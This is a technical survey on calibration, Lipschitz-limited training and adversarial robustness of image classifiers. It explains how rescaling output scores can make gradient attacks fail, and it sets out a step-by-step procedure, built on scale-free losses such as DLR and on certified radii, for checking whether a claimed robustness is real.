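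They also trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training photos. With a small $\tau$, accuracy on new photos stayed close to accuracy on the training photos, but both levelled off at a low value, a sign of underfitting. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small network with its sensitivity limited to 1 reached 88.2% on new photos. This is respectable for its size, although ordinary networks reach about 93% in the *LiST* experiments below.

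Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, describe the same problem as a "shrinking output distribution". Training that minimizes the Lipschitz constant squeezes the scores together, while the loss still expects them to be spread out as widely as before. Some examples therefore stay too close to the boundary. Their solution is to build the Lipschitz constant into the loss. For two classes, with a single score $f(x)$, a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and an upper bound $K$ on the Lipschitz constant, they replace the score in the loss with

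$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{f(x)}{K} - y\varepsilon\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\varepsilon}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance training should keep between the examples and the boundary. In this two-class form, the developer chooses $p$ between 0 and 0.5, and a larger $p$ gives a milder penalty for examples that are too close. Dividing all the scores by $c$ also divides $K$ by $c$, so $f(x)/K$ does not change and shrinking the scores cannot lower this part of the loss. Shrinking can lower a small penalty on $K$ itself, which the loss also includes, but changing the weight of this penalty from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-3}$ barely affected the results.

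After this division, the Lipschitz constant that matters is $1/\sigma$, whatever the network's own constant is. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, $1/\sigma$ is 46 for $p = 0.001$ and 184 for $p = 10^{-12}$. The developer can therefore choose a steep function when the classes are easy to separate.

Losch and colleagues demonstrate this on "two moons", a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents. They arranged the points so that a boundary could stay exactly 0.15 away from both classes. The earlier training loss of Leino and colleagues, which does not adjust to the shrinking scores, produced a boundary too smooth to follow the crescents. The network trained with it failed to certify some points at that distance, and when the researchers required larger distances, the boundary became almost a straight line. With the adjusted loss and $p = 10^{-12}$, the network correctly classified and certified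 every point.

The gains on photos were smaller. On CIFAR-10, for one network design, certified accuracy for $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 36/255 rose from 59.6% to 61.4%, and ordinary accuracy from 77.4% to 77.6%. The constant after the loss's rescaling rose from 7.4 to 11.6, so the network became slightly more robust even though the limit was looser. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photos, certified accuracy for another design rose from 21.0% to 26.0%. There was no gain over one competing method, whose loss already had similar properties.

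These experiments also show that the raw Lipschitz constant is a poor guide to certified accuracy. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had certified accuracies of 61.3% and 61.4%, but the bounds on their raw constants differed about tenfold, at 709 and 72.

Making the penalty milder, which lowers $1/\sigma$, had a mixed effect. As $p$ rose from 0.01 to 0.8, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy rose to a peak of 61.9% at $p = 0.4$. Beyond that point, flattening the function further reduced both.

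A larger margin between scores does not guarantee a larger distance to the decision boundary, because the scores may change rapidly near it. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore penalize small certified radii directly, and they develop a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant so that the penalty does not restrict the network more than necessary.

### Using calibration to choose the limit

The developer still has to choose a limit, and *LiST* proposes to let calibration decide. The method begins with a limit of 1 and sets aside 10% of the training data. After each pass through the rest, it finds the temperature $T$ that would best calibrate the network on the held-out part. It does not divide the scores by $T$ and stop there, as ordinary temperature scaling would, but changes the limit for the next pass:

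$$L_{\text{next}} = \frac{L_{\text{current}}}{T}$$

The method divides the limit by the best temperature $T$, which lowers the limit when the network is overconfident ($T > 1$) and raises it when the network is underconfident ($T < 1$). For example, if the limit is 64 and $T$ is 1.25, the next limit is 51.2. Early in training the network has learned little and its confidence is low, so the limit rises quickly. Later the network becomes overconfident and the limit falls until $T$ settles near 1. The method then fixes the limit and trains for another 100 passes on all the data, including the held-out part.

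On CIFAR-10 the limit settled at about 34.7. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to final limits within 3% of one another. The researchers prove that a limit with $T = 1$ exists, assuming that the best temperature changes continuously with the limit and that networks are underconfident under very tight limits and overconfident under very loose ones. They do not prove that it is the only one.

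They also compared rescaling a trained network with training networks under different fixed limits. A trained network with $L = 1$ was best calibrated after they multiplied its scores by about 1.85, which raised its Lipschitz constant to about 1.85. Among the networks trained under different limits, the one with $L = 32$ was best calibrated. Rescaling left the first network's decision boundary unchanged, while training with $L = 32$ allowed a more accurate boundary, which justified much higher confidence.

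The table shows the main results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. All networks are versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. A positive value in the fourth column means underconfidence. The attack column gives accuracy against AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, with perturbations of up to 0.5 in $\ell_2$ distance. Certified accuracy is for perturbations of up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

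| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy minus confidence (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 4.7 | −4.7 | 0.3 | none |
| Focal loss | 93.1 | 1.7 | −1.6 | 0.1 | none |
| Adversarial | 87.0 | 7.7 | −7.6 | 61.9 | none |
| Fixed $L = 1$ | 63.1 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Fixed $L = 4$ | 78.2 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
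| Fixed $L = 16$ | 85.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| Fixed $L = 32$ | 86.7 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| Fixed $L = 128$ | 88.6 | 5.5 | −5.5 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| Calibrated $L$, offset 0 | 86.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| Calibrated $L$, offset 3 | 76.9 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

The tightest limit, $L = 1$, is a bad choice by every measure in the table. Compared with the $L = 4$ network, the $L = 1$ network is 15 points less accurate and does worse under attack. Its certified accuracy is 6 points lower, and its calibration error is almost 10 points higher. It can certify a larger share of its right answers, 89% against 79%, but it has far fewer of them. Its average confidence is only about 40%, so all of its calibration error is underconfidence.

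Ranking these two networks by the Lipschitz constant alone would put them in the wrong order. This failure is more serious than the one with rescaling, which improved the measure without changing the decisions, because here the decisions get worse even though the measure improves.

Above $L = 4$, accuracy and calibration improve for a while as certified accuracy falls. Part of that fall occurs because the proof is weak, not because the decisions are fragile. At $L = 32$, 41.9% of images withstand attacks of size 0.5, but the method can certify only 30.8% against perturbations less than a third as large. At $L = 128$, it can certify almost no images, although about a third withstand attacks of size 0.5.

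Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well, which improves calibration. The network in the focal-loss row is well calibrated, but attacks defeat it almost every time.

The offset in the last two rows is a fixed number subtracted from the right class's score before the softmax in the training loss. With an offset of 3, a right class that leads by 3 counts as tied, so training must produce larger margins. The offset does not apply after training, so these margins make the network more confident and allow a tighter limit on sensitivity without underconfidence.

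With an offset of 3, the network is about as robust as the one with $L = 4$. Its certified accuracy is 63.1% against 62.1%, and its accuracy is 76.9% against 78.2%. Its calibration error is much lower, at 1.2 points against 13.5. A network can therefore reach that level of robustness without the underconfidence seen at $L = 4$.

However, the researchers compared all the networks without temperature scaling. A developer with some held-out data could have corrected much of the underconfidence at $L = 4$ by rescaling, without losing accuracy or certified accuracy. The method's advantage is that it produces calibrated networks directly and removes the need to search over limits. It still needs held-out data, but it can train on those data afterwards.

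The result with no offset is also less certain than it looks in the table. In a separate comparison, *LiST* reports a certified accuracy of only 25.8%, not 34.5%, for a network with the same final limit of 34.66, so the apparent advantage over the fixed limit of 32 may not be real. In single runs on harder data, the method kept calibration error low, at 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, but certified accuracy was only 10.4% and 12.9%.

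### What rescaling can repair afterwards

Temperature scaling can restore an underconfident network's confidence without reducing its robustness, because rescaling the scores does not change the certified radius. In the running example, multiplying the shrunken scores by ten brings back the original classifier exactly.

Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature between 0 and 1, because the scores have to grow. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that the standard search for a temperature worked well for overconfident networks but not for underconfident ones. A developer should therefore check the calibration again after rescaling.

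Rescaling a network's scores after training cannot correct the labels it gets wrong. The *LiST* network with $L = 1$ is right 63.1% of the time at any temperature. In the example with two groups and $L = 1$, the classifier gives the small group the wrong label with a confidence of 0.79, and no positive multiplier can correct that label or bring the confidence below 0.5.

This classifier is also underconfident on the large group and badly overconfident on the small one. The two errors cancel in the signed figure, which is zero, but the expected calibration error is 0.16. Temperature scaling applies the same number to every input, so it cannot raise confidence on the large group while lowering it on the small one.

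### Adversarial training and confidence

Adversarial training does not limit the Lipschitz constant, so nothing forces the margins to stay small. Researchers have nevertheless often associated it with lower confidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained counterparts and found that the adversarially trained ones were consistently less overconfident, even on unperturbed images. In the *LiST* table, however, the adversarially trained network is overconfident by 7.6 points and the ordinary one by 4.7. With a variant that trains against attacks on confidence, the figure is 8.3 points.

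Much of this disagreement may come from the definitions. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence $o$ as the average confidence of wrong predictions, and underconfidence $u$ as the average shortfall from full confidence among right ones. These are related to the signed error by

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} = o \cdot P(\text{wrong}) - u \cdot P(\text{right}).$$

A network that is wrong more often can therefore have a lower $o$ and still be more overconfident overall. The *LiST* figures fit this explanation. Adversarial training lowered average confidence from about 97.7% to 94.6%, but accuracy fell about twice as far, from 93.0% to 87.0%.

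Such a loss of accuracy is common. *VanillaBench* (2026) measured how much robust training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images and found a substantial drop even when comparing networks of the same design. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the robust networks it examined had accuracies of 50% to 84%, compared with 93.6% for the reference.

Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on unperturbed images, but they report a large difference in average calibration error on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the others. These values are not comparable with the calibration errors in *LiST*, because a value of 0.67 for accurate, confident networks must come from a different calculation. The usual expected calibration error cannot exceed the error rate plus the gap between average confidence and 1, so a network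 that is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 0.98 has a calibration error of at most 0.07.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison of 326 image classifiers on ImageNet, found little effect on calibration in either direction. For the 11 designs that had both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, average calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 with adversarial training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all 326 classifiers, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. The calibration measure is unsigned, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

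Together, these studies do not support a general rule that adversarially trained networks are underconfident or that they are well calibrated. A developer has to measure each network's signed error and can then use temperature scaling to correct an overall bias.

### What underconfidence costs a user

Underconfidence can be harmful because many users act on a classifier's confidence, for example by accepting predictions above a threshold and passing the rest to a person. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a human review, accepting a prediction is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is at least 0.9. With a calibrated classifier, the user can set the threshold at 0.9.

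In the running example, the original classifier reaches this threshold whenever $|x|$ is at least 0.275. Out of 1,000 cases, it answers about 725, getting about 13 wrong, and sends the other 275 to a person. Dividing the scores by ten lowers the highest possible confidence to 0.69, so all 1,000 cases go to a person. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, the original classifier costs about 406 and the rescaled one costs 1,000. Accepting every answer regardless of confidence would cost about 866.

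The same threshold would also reject too many correct answers from the *LiST* network with $L = 1$, whose average confidence is 23 points below its accuracy. With an overconfident network, too many of the accepted answers are wrong.

Researchers have paid less attention to underconfidence than to overconfidence. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) use an attack to find underconfident examples, then add them to the training data alongside the usual adversarial examples to try to improve calibration.

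A user can avoid some of these problems by using held-out data to find the threshold at which accepted predictions are right often enough, instead of fixing it at 0.9. In a two-class problem, rescaling preserves the order of predictions by confidence, so this procedure selects the same cases before and after rescaling. With more classes, the order can change somewhat because the confidence also depends on the lower scores.

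This approach works only if right predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, and robust training does not guarantee that. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested adversarially trained networks as selective classifiers, which can withhold a prediction when uncertainty is high. Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with a better ranking of right predictions above wrong ones by confidence. Compared with standard adversarial training, one method raised the average of ordinary and attacked accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90%, but its confidence was slightly worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

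They also measured the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that a network could answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. For three strong training methods, the share was 26%, 23% and 18%. The network that reached 23% classified 55.4% of the attacked images correctly, so it could have answered about 58% of them at that error rate if its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. They improved the ranking with a new training method that limits how far an attack can change both the predicted probabilities and the strength of the evidence behind them.

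## How to check that small scores have not merely defeated the attack

Most robustness figures come from running an attack on each test image and counting the images that the network still classifies correctly, not from a proof. This count includes any image whose adversarial examples the attack failed to find. The resulting accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave it far too high. Certified guarantees avoid this problem because they need no attack.

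Rescaling the scores does not change any decision, so it cannot create or remove an adversarial example, but it can change whether an attack finds one. Accuracy under attack should pass the rescaling test, but in practice it can depend heavily on the size of the scores.

### How the size of the scores affects an attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. It takes a step that way, moves the result back if it has left the permitted range, and repeats. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the right class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient:

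$$\nabla \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla z_i$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0, so the expression is also close to 0. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number causes this wherever the classifier is right.

With two classes, the size of the gradient is $s/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $s$ is its slope. At $x = 0.5$ in the running example, with A as the right class, this gives:

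| Scores | Margin | Confidence | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 100 | 400 | almost 1 | about $10^{-171}$ |
| Multiplied by 10 | 40 | almost 1 | about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Original | 4 | 0.982 | 0.144 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.321 |
| Divided by 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.501 | 0.004 |

The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so a computer stores the gradient in the top row as exactly 0. An attack with a limit of 0.6 could change the class by moving the input just over 0.5 to the left. But because the stored gradient is 0, the attack never moves the input, and the test counts the input as robust.

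Dividing the scores does not have this effect, because even after division by 1,000 the gradient is far above the rounding limit. When the $\ell_\infty$ distance limits the perturbation, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient works as well as a large one. Croce and Hein give the example of a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD was ineffective against it, but dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more successful.

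Small scores can still hinder an attack in other ways. Some attacks take steps proportional to the gradient, so 100 steps of 0.1 times the gradient would move the input by only about 0.04 in the bottom row of the table. With more than two classes, shrinking the scores also changes the gradient's direction. As all the probabilities approach $1/K$, the attack pushes the right class's score below the average of all the scores, though it would do better to push it below the closest rival's score.

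Rounding can also hinder attackers who see only the probabilities. If the example's scores are divided by 10,000 and the system reports three decimals, every input gets a probability of 0.500. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports that text classifiers seem more robust when their confidence is always close to 1 or always close to $1/K$. In both cases the confidence hardly varies, so the attack has little to guide its search.

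### Defensive distillation enlarged the scores

The best-known defence to fail in this way made the scores larger. In distillation, one network learns from another network's probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned this into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a first network with a softmax that divides the scores by a temperature $T$, then used its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design, again at temperature $T$. They set $T$ back to 1 when using the second network.

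The success rate of Papernot and colleagues' attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed this to the factor of $1/T$ in the sensitivity of the probabilities to the input, where $T$ is the temperature. For fixed scores, raising $T$ therefore makes the probabilities less sensitive, and they expected the network to stay less sensitive after $T$ returned to 1.

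But training also changes the scores. If the softmax divides them by 100, the network learns scores about 100 times larger to compensate. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the sum of the scores' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. When $T$ is set back to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these large scores, which puts the confidence so close to 1 that the gradient usually rounds to zero.

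Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ again inside the attack and made two smaller changes to it. The attack then made the distilled digit classifier assign 96.4% of images to a wrong class that the attacker chose, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average.

Carlini and Wagner then introduced stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). These attacks use differences between scores instead of the cross-entropy, and they succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. They needed a somewhat larger average $\ell_2$ perturbation for distilled networks, at 2.2 compared with 1.76 on digits and 0.60 compared with 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have moved the boundaries a little, but far less than the original success rates suggested.

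Rescaling the scores did not make every attack work again. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) had reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stops the single-step fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that this attack still failed after they divided the scores by $T$, and they could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers can evade the original defence and proposed a revised version.

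### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) describes two defences that add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the scores of two images. Adversarial logit pairing compares an original image with its attacked version, so the penalty resembles a limit on output variation at the training images. Clean logit pairing compares two random training images, usually from different classes.

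Clean logit pairing trains a classifier to give similar scores to different images, even a cat and a truck. This seemed to make the classifier much more robust, though it should not have helped. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was simply making the scores smaller, so they tried penalizing the size of the scores directly, which they called logit squeezing. A digit classifier trained with logit squeezing and random noise added to its training images kept 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training, which takes far more computation. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training.

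The ImageNet attacks behind that figure took at most 10 steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the published network, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their figures came from other, unreleased networks.

For *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with all three methods. Their strongest attack used more and larger steps and many random starting points (10,000 on digits and 100 on CIFAR-10). The table gives percent accuracy under attack, with each pixel changed by up to 76.5/255 on digits and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

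| Training | Digits, default attack | Digits, strongest attack | CIFAR-10, default attack | CIFAR-10, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |

Logit squeezing looks like the best method in the table under the default attack on CIFAR-10, but it loses almost all its accuracy under the strongest attack. Adversarial logit pairing keeps much more of its accuracy, probably because it trains on attacked images. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

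The attack fails for a different reason than it does against defensive distillation. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit squeezing and logit pairing had created many local maxima, where an attack gets stuck. Rescaling the scores cannot remove these maxima. With two classes, the cross-entropy falls as the margin grows at any scale, so the maxima stay in the same places. The attack worked better when it took larger steps from many different starting points.

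### Label smoothing as a replacement for adversarial training

Label smoothing shrinks the margins by changing the training labels. With $K$ classes, the network learns to give the right class a probability of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$ and each of the others $\alpha/K$, instead of 1 and 0. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) used values of $\alpha$ as high as 0.95. With ten classes, the targets are then 0.145 for the right class and 0.095 for each of the others, a margin of only 0.42 between their logits.

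Their reasoning began with an estimate of the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes the class from $y$ to a rival $j$, assuming that the scores are roughly linear near the image:

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|_1}$$

The ratio of margin to sensitivity, like a certified radius, does not change when the scores are rescaled. Shafahi and colleagues observed that adversarial training reduces both the margin and the gradients, but the gradients more. They hoped that forcing the margins down would reduce the gradients even further.

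Smoothing alone did not make the classifiers more robust, because the smaller margins cancelled the benefit of the smaller gradients. Without noise in training, PGD reduced the accuracy of every smoothed or squeezed digit classifier to 0.00%. With noise, the results looked impressive. A squeezed CIFAR-10 network trained with noise kept 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for an adversarially trained one, and was also more accurate on unperturbed images.

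But their own results depended on the choice of loss. When the attack used the difference between scores instead of the cross-entropy, the squeezed network's lead shrank from 6.7 points to 1.9. The same change cut one smoothed network's accuracy from 53.93% to 40.68%, whereas the adversarially trained network's accuracy rose by about a point. Lengthening the attack to 1,000 steps cut another squeezed network's accuracy from 52.30% to 40.94%, and Shafahi and colleagues concede that it is less robust against such attacks than an adversarially trained network.

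They had checked whether an attack with no limit on the perturbation reduces accuracy to zero, a common test for a broken attack. Their networks passed, although the 20-step attack overstated the robustness of one of them by at least 11 points.

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) also proposed smoothing as a defence, citing the smaller gradients, but claimed a benefit only "at least against gradient-based attack methods". *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) then found that attacks with larger steps, restarts and different starting points defeat smoothed networks, and concluded that smoothing brings no real or stable robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately combines label smoothing with a weak form of adversarial training to build a network that makes attacks fail.

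### A loss that ignores the scale

Carlini and Wagner's difference between scores does not vanish at high confidence, but its size still depends on the scale. Croce and Hein divide it by another difference between scores, giving what they call the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once the predicted class changes.

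Replacing every score $z_i$ by $az_i + b$, with $a$ positive, does not change the DLR loss. The order of the scores stays the same, $b$ cancels within each difference, and $a$ cancels between the numerator and denominator. For example, if the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is right, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Dividing the scores by 10 gives $-0.2/0.4$ and multiplying them by 100 gives $-200/400$, which both equal −0.5. The cross-entropy does change, from 0.143 for the original scores to 0.912 after the division and about $10^{-87}$ after the multiplication. Since the DLR loss is the same function of the input at every scale, its gradient is the same too.

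The formula uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest in its place, the ratio would equal 1 for every correctly classified input and give the attack no direction to follow. The formula therefore needs at least three classes, and a version that aims at a chosen wrong class needs at least four.

Croce and Hein combine this loss with an attack that starts with large steps and halves their size when progress stalls. Their complete test, AutoAttack, runs this attack once with the cross-entropy and once with the targeted DLR loss. It also runs an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients but tries random changes and keeps those that help. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that, on some adversarially trained digit classifiers, this method outperformed attacks with full access to the network.

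AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. For 48 of 49 networks from published defences, it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. For one network, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the DLR attack.

### A procedure for checking a claim

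The failures above suggest four steps for testing a classifier:

1. Make copies of the classifier with the scores multiplied and divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, and run the same attack on each. All copies make the same decisions, so an adversarial example for one is an adversarial example for all, and any difference in accuracy is a failure of the attack.
2. Attack again with a scale-free loss such as DLR, using many steps, large initial steps and several random starting points.
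3. Add an attack that uses no gradients, preferably one based on random search. Attacks that estimate gradients from the outputs can get stuck in the same places as PGD. Mosbach and colleagues tried one on the squeezed digit classifier, and it left accuracy at 54.1%, when the true figure was at most 5.0%.
4. Count only the images that survive everything, and compare the attacks with one another.

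Three CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's evaluation show what the comparison can reveal. The figures are accuracies in percent, for perturbations of about 8/255 per pixel.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Random search | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Very large scores | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
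| Misleading gradients | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

In the first row, the two gradient attacks agree and random search is weaker, so there is no sign of a problem. In the second, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples, and the scale-free loss shows that this attack has failed. The accuracy originally reported for this network was 43.2%, so it did not come from the failing attack. In the third, random search is stronger than both gradient attacks, and stopping at the second step would have overstated accuracy by about 14 points.

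Another warning sign is accuracy that rises when the attack may make larger changes, since every smaller perturbation is still available to it.

### The same problem in 2025 and 2026

Large scores can still interfere with attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies ballot-reading networks that often give one of two classes a probability of exactly 1. Rounding then turns the gradients into zeros, so the researchers had to use a modified DLR loss to attack the networks. For one design, they also found that the attack's effect did not grow steadily with the permitted perturbation.

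*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports strong robustness for networks trained at high temperatures and explains it partly by the small gradients that PGD gets from them. This resembles the argument made for defensive distillation ten years earlier. Small gradients are as consistent with a failing attack as with a robust network, so they cannot support the claim without the other steps.

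*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) used the scale-free DLR loss to test its own method, which trains a network on selectively masked images. The network resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under the DLR attack. Adding a penalty on the variance of the scores, among other changes, improved that accuracy. This penalty resembles logit squeezing. Shrinking the scores cannot by itself defeat the DLR attack, but local maxima can, so the improved network also needs to be tested with random search.

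*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the classifier's scores by a new random positive number $a$ at every query, which misleads attackers who compare outputs across queries. The scaling changes no decisions, so every adversarial example remains. An attacker who receives precise probabilities for at least three classes could also cancel $a$. Since $\ln p_i - \ln p_j = a(z_i - z_j)$, where $z_i$ is the unscaled score for class $i$, ratios of such differences do not depend on $a$, and the DLR loss is one of these ratios. Anyone evaluating such a system should remove the random factor first.

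When the attack is strong enough, lower confidence alone gives almost no protection. In the comparison in *LiST*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with label smoothing is 93.1% accurate and underconfident by 4.8 points, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.57%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.28%. The adversarially trained network is 61.9% accurate under the same attack, although it is overconfident.

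## Defining robustness by distance to a changed decision, with abstention

A proof that no perturbation of a stated size changes the predicted class holds against every attack, including future ones. It gives a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted class. Rescaling the scores changes no decision, so it cannot change this distance. Computing the distance exactly takes too long for large networks, but the margin and the Lipschitz constant can be used to calculate a lower bound.

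### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose the scores together have a Lipschitz constant of $L$ in $\ell_2$ distance, and the network predicts class $y$. A perturbation of size $r$ changes the list of scores by some $\Delta z$ whose length is at most $Lr$. The lead of class $y$ over another class $j$ then changes by $\Delta z_y - \Delta z_j$. For any two numbers, $(a-b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$, so

$$|\Delta z_y - \Delta z_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta z\| \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,r.$$

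No other class can catch up while $\sqrt{2}Lr$ is smaller than the margin $m$. The certified radius is therefore

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and used it to certify much larger networks than earlier methods could handle. Dividing the scores by $c$ divides both $m$ and $L$ by $c$, so their ratio stays the same.

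In the running example, a perturbation of size $r$ changes the scores by $4r$ and $-4r$, so $L = \sqrt{4^2+4^2} = 4\sqrt{2}$. The margin is $8|x|$ and the certified radius is $8|x|/8 = |x|$. Dividing the scores by ten gives a certified radius of $0.8|x|/0.8$, which is again $|x|$. Both equal the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary at 0.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 photo. An ordinary network's margin is 10.2 at the photo but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photo.

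The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is specific to $\ell_2$ distance. With $\ell_\infty$ distance for both the input and the scores, the formula becomes $m/(2L)$, because one score can fall by $Lr$ while another rises by $Lr$. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) gives a condition for $\ell_\infty$ distance that amounts to a radius of $2m/L$. In the running example, where $L$ is 4 by this measure, that condition would falsely certify a radius of $4|x|$, four times the true distance.

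### When the Lipschitz bound is too high or too low

For a real network, $L$ is an upper bound computed from the layers, and a bound five times too high makes the certified radius five times too small. Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors can easily give a bound that is too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, but each has a largest stretching factor of 2, so the computed bound is 4.

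Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this slack on a classifier of small images. For an ordinary network, the bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, but the median perturbation an attack needed to change the class was 0.97. They then trained a network to have large certified radii, which reduced the ratio to 1.42 and raised the median radius to 1.02. This gain cannot come only from a tighter calculation, because the new network's median certified radius is larger than the median perturbation that fooled the old one.

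The certificate is false if the bound is too low, and only pessimistic if it is too high. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a layer's stretching factor, approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping it early therefore inflates the certified radius.

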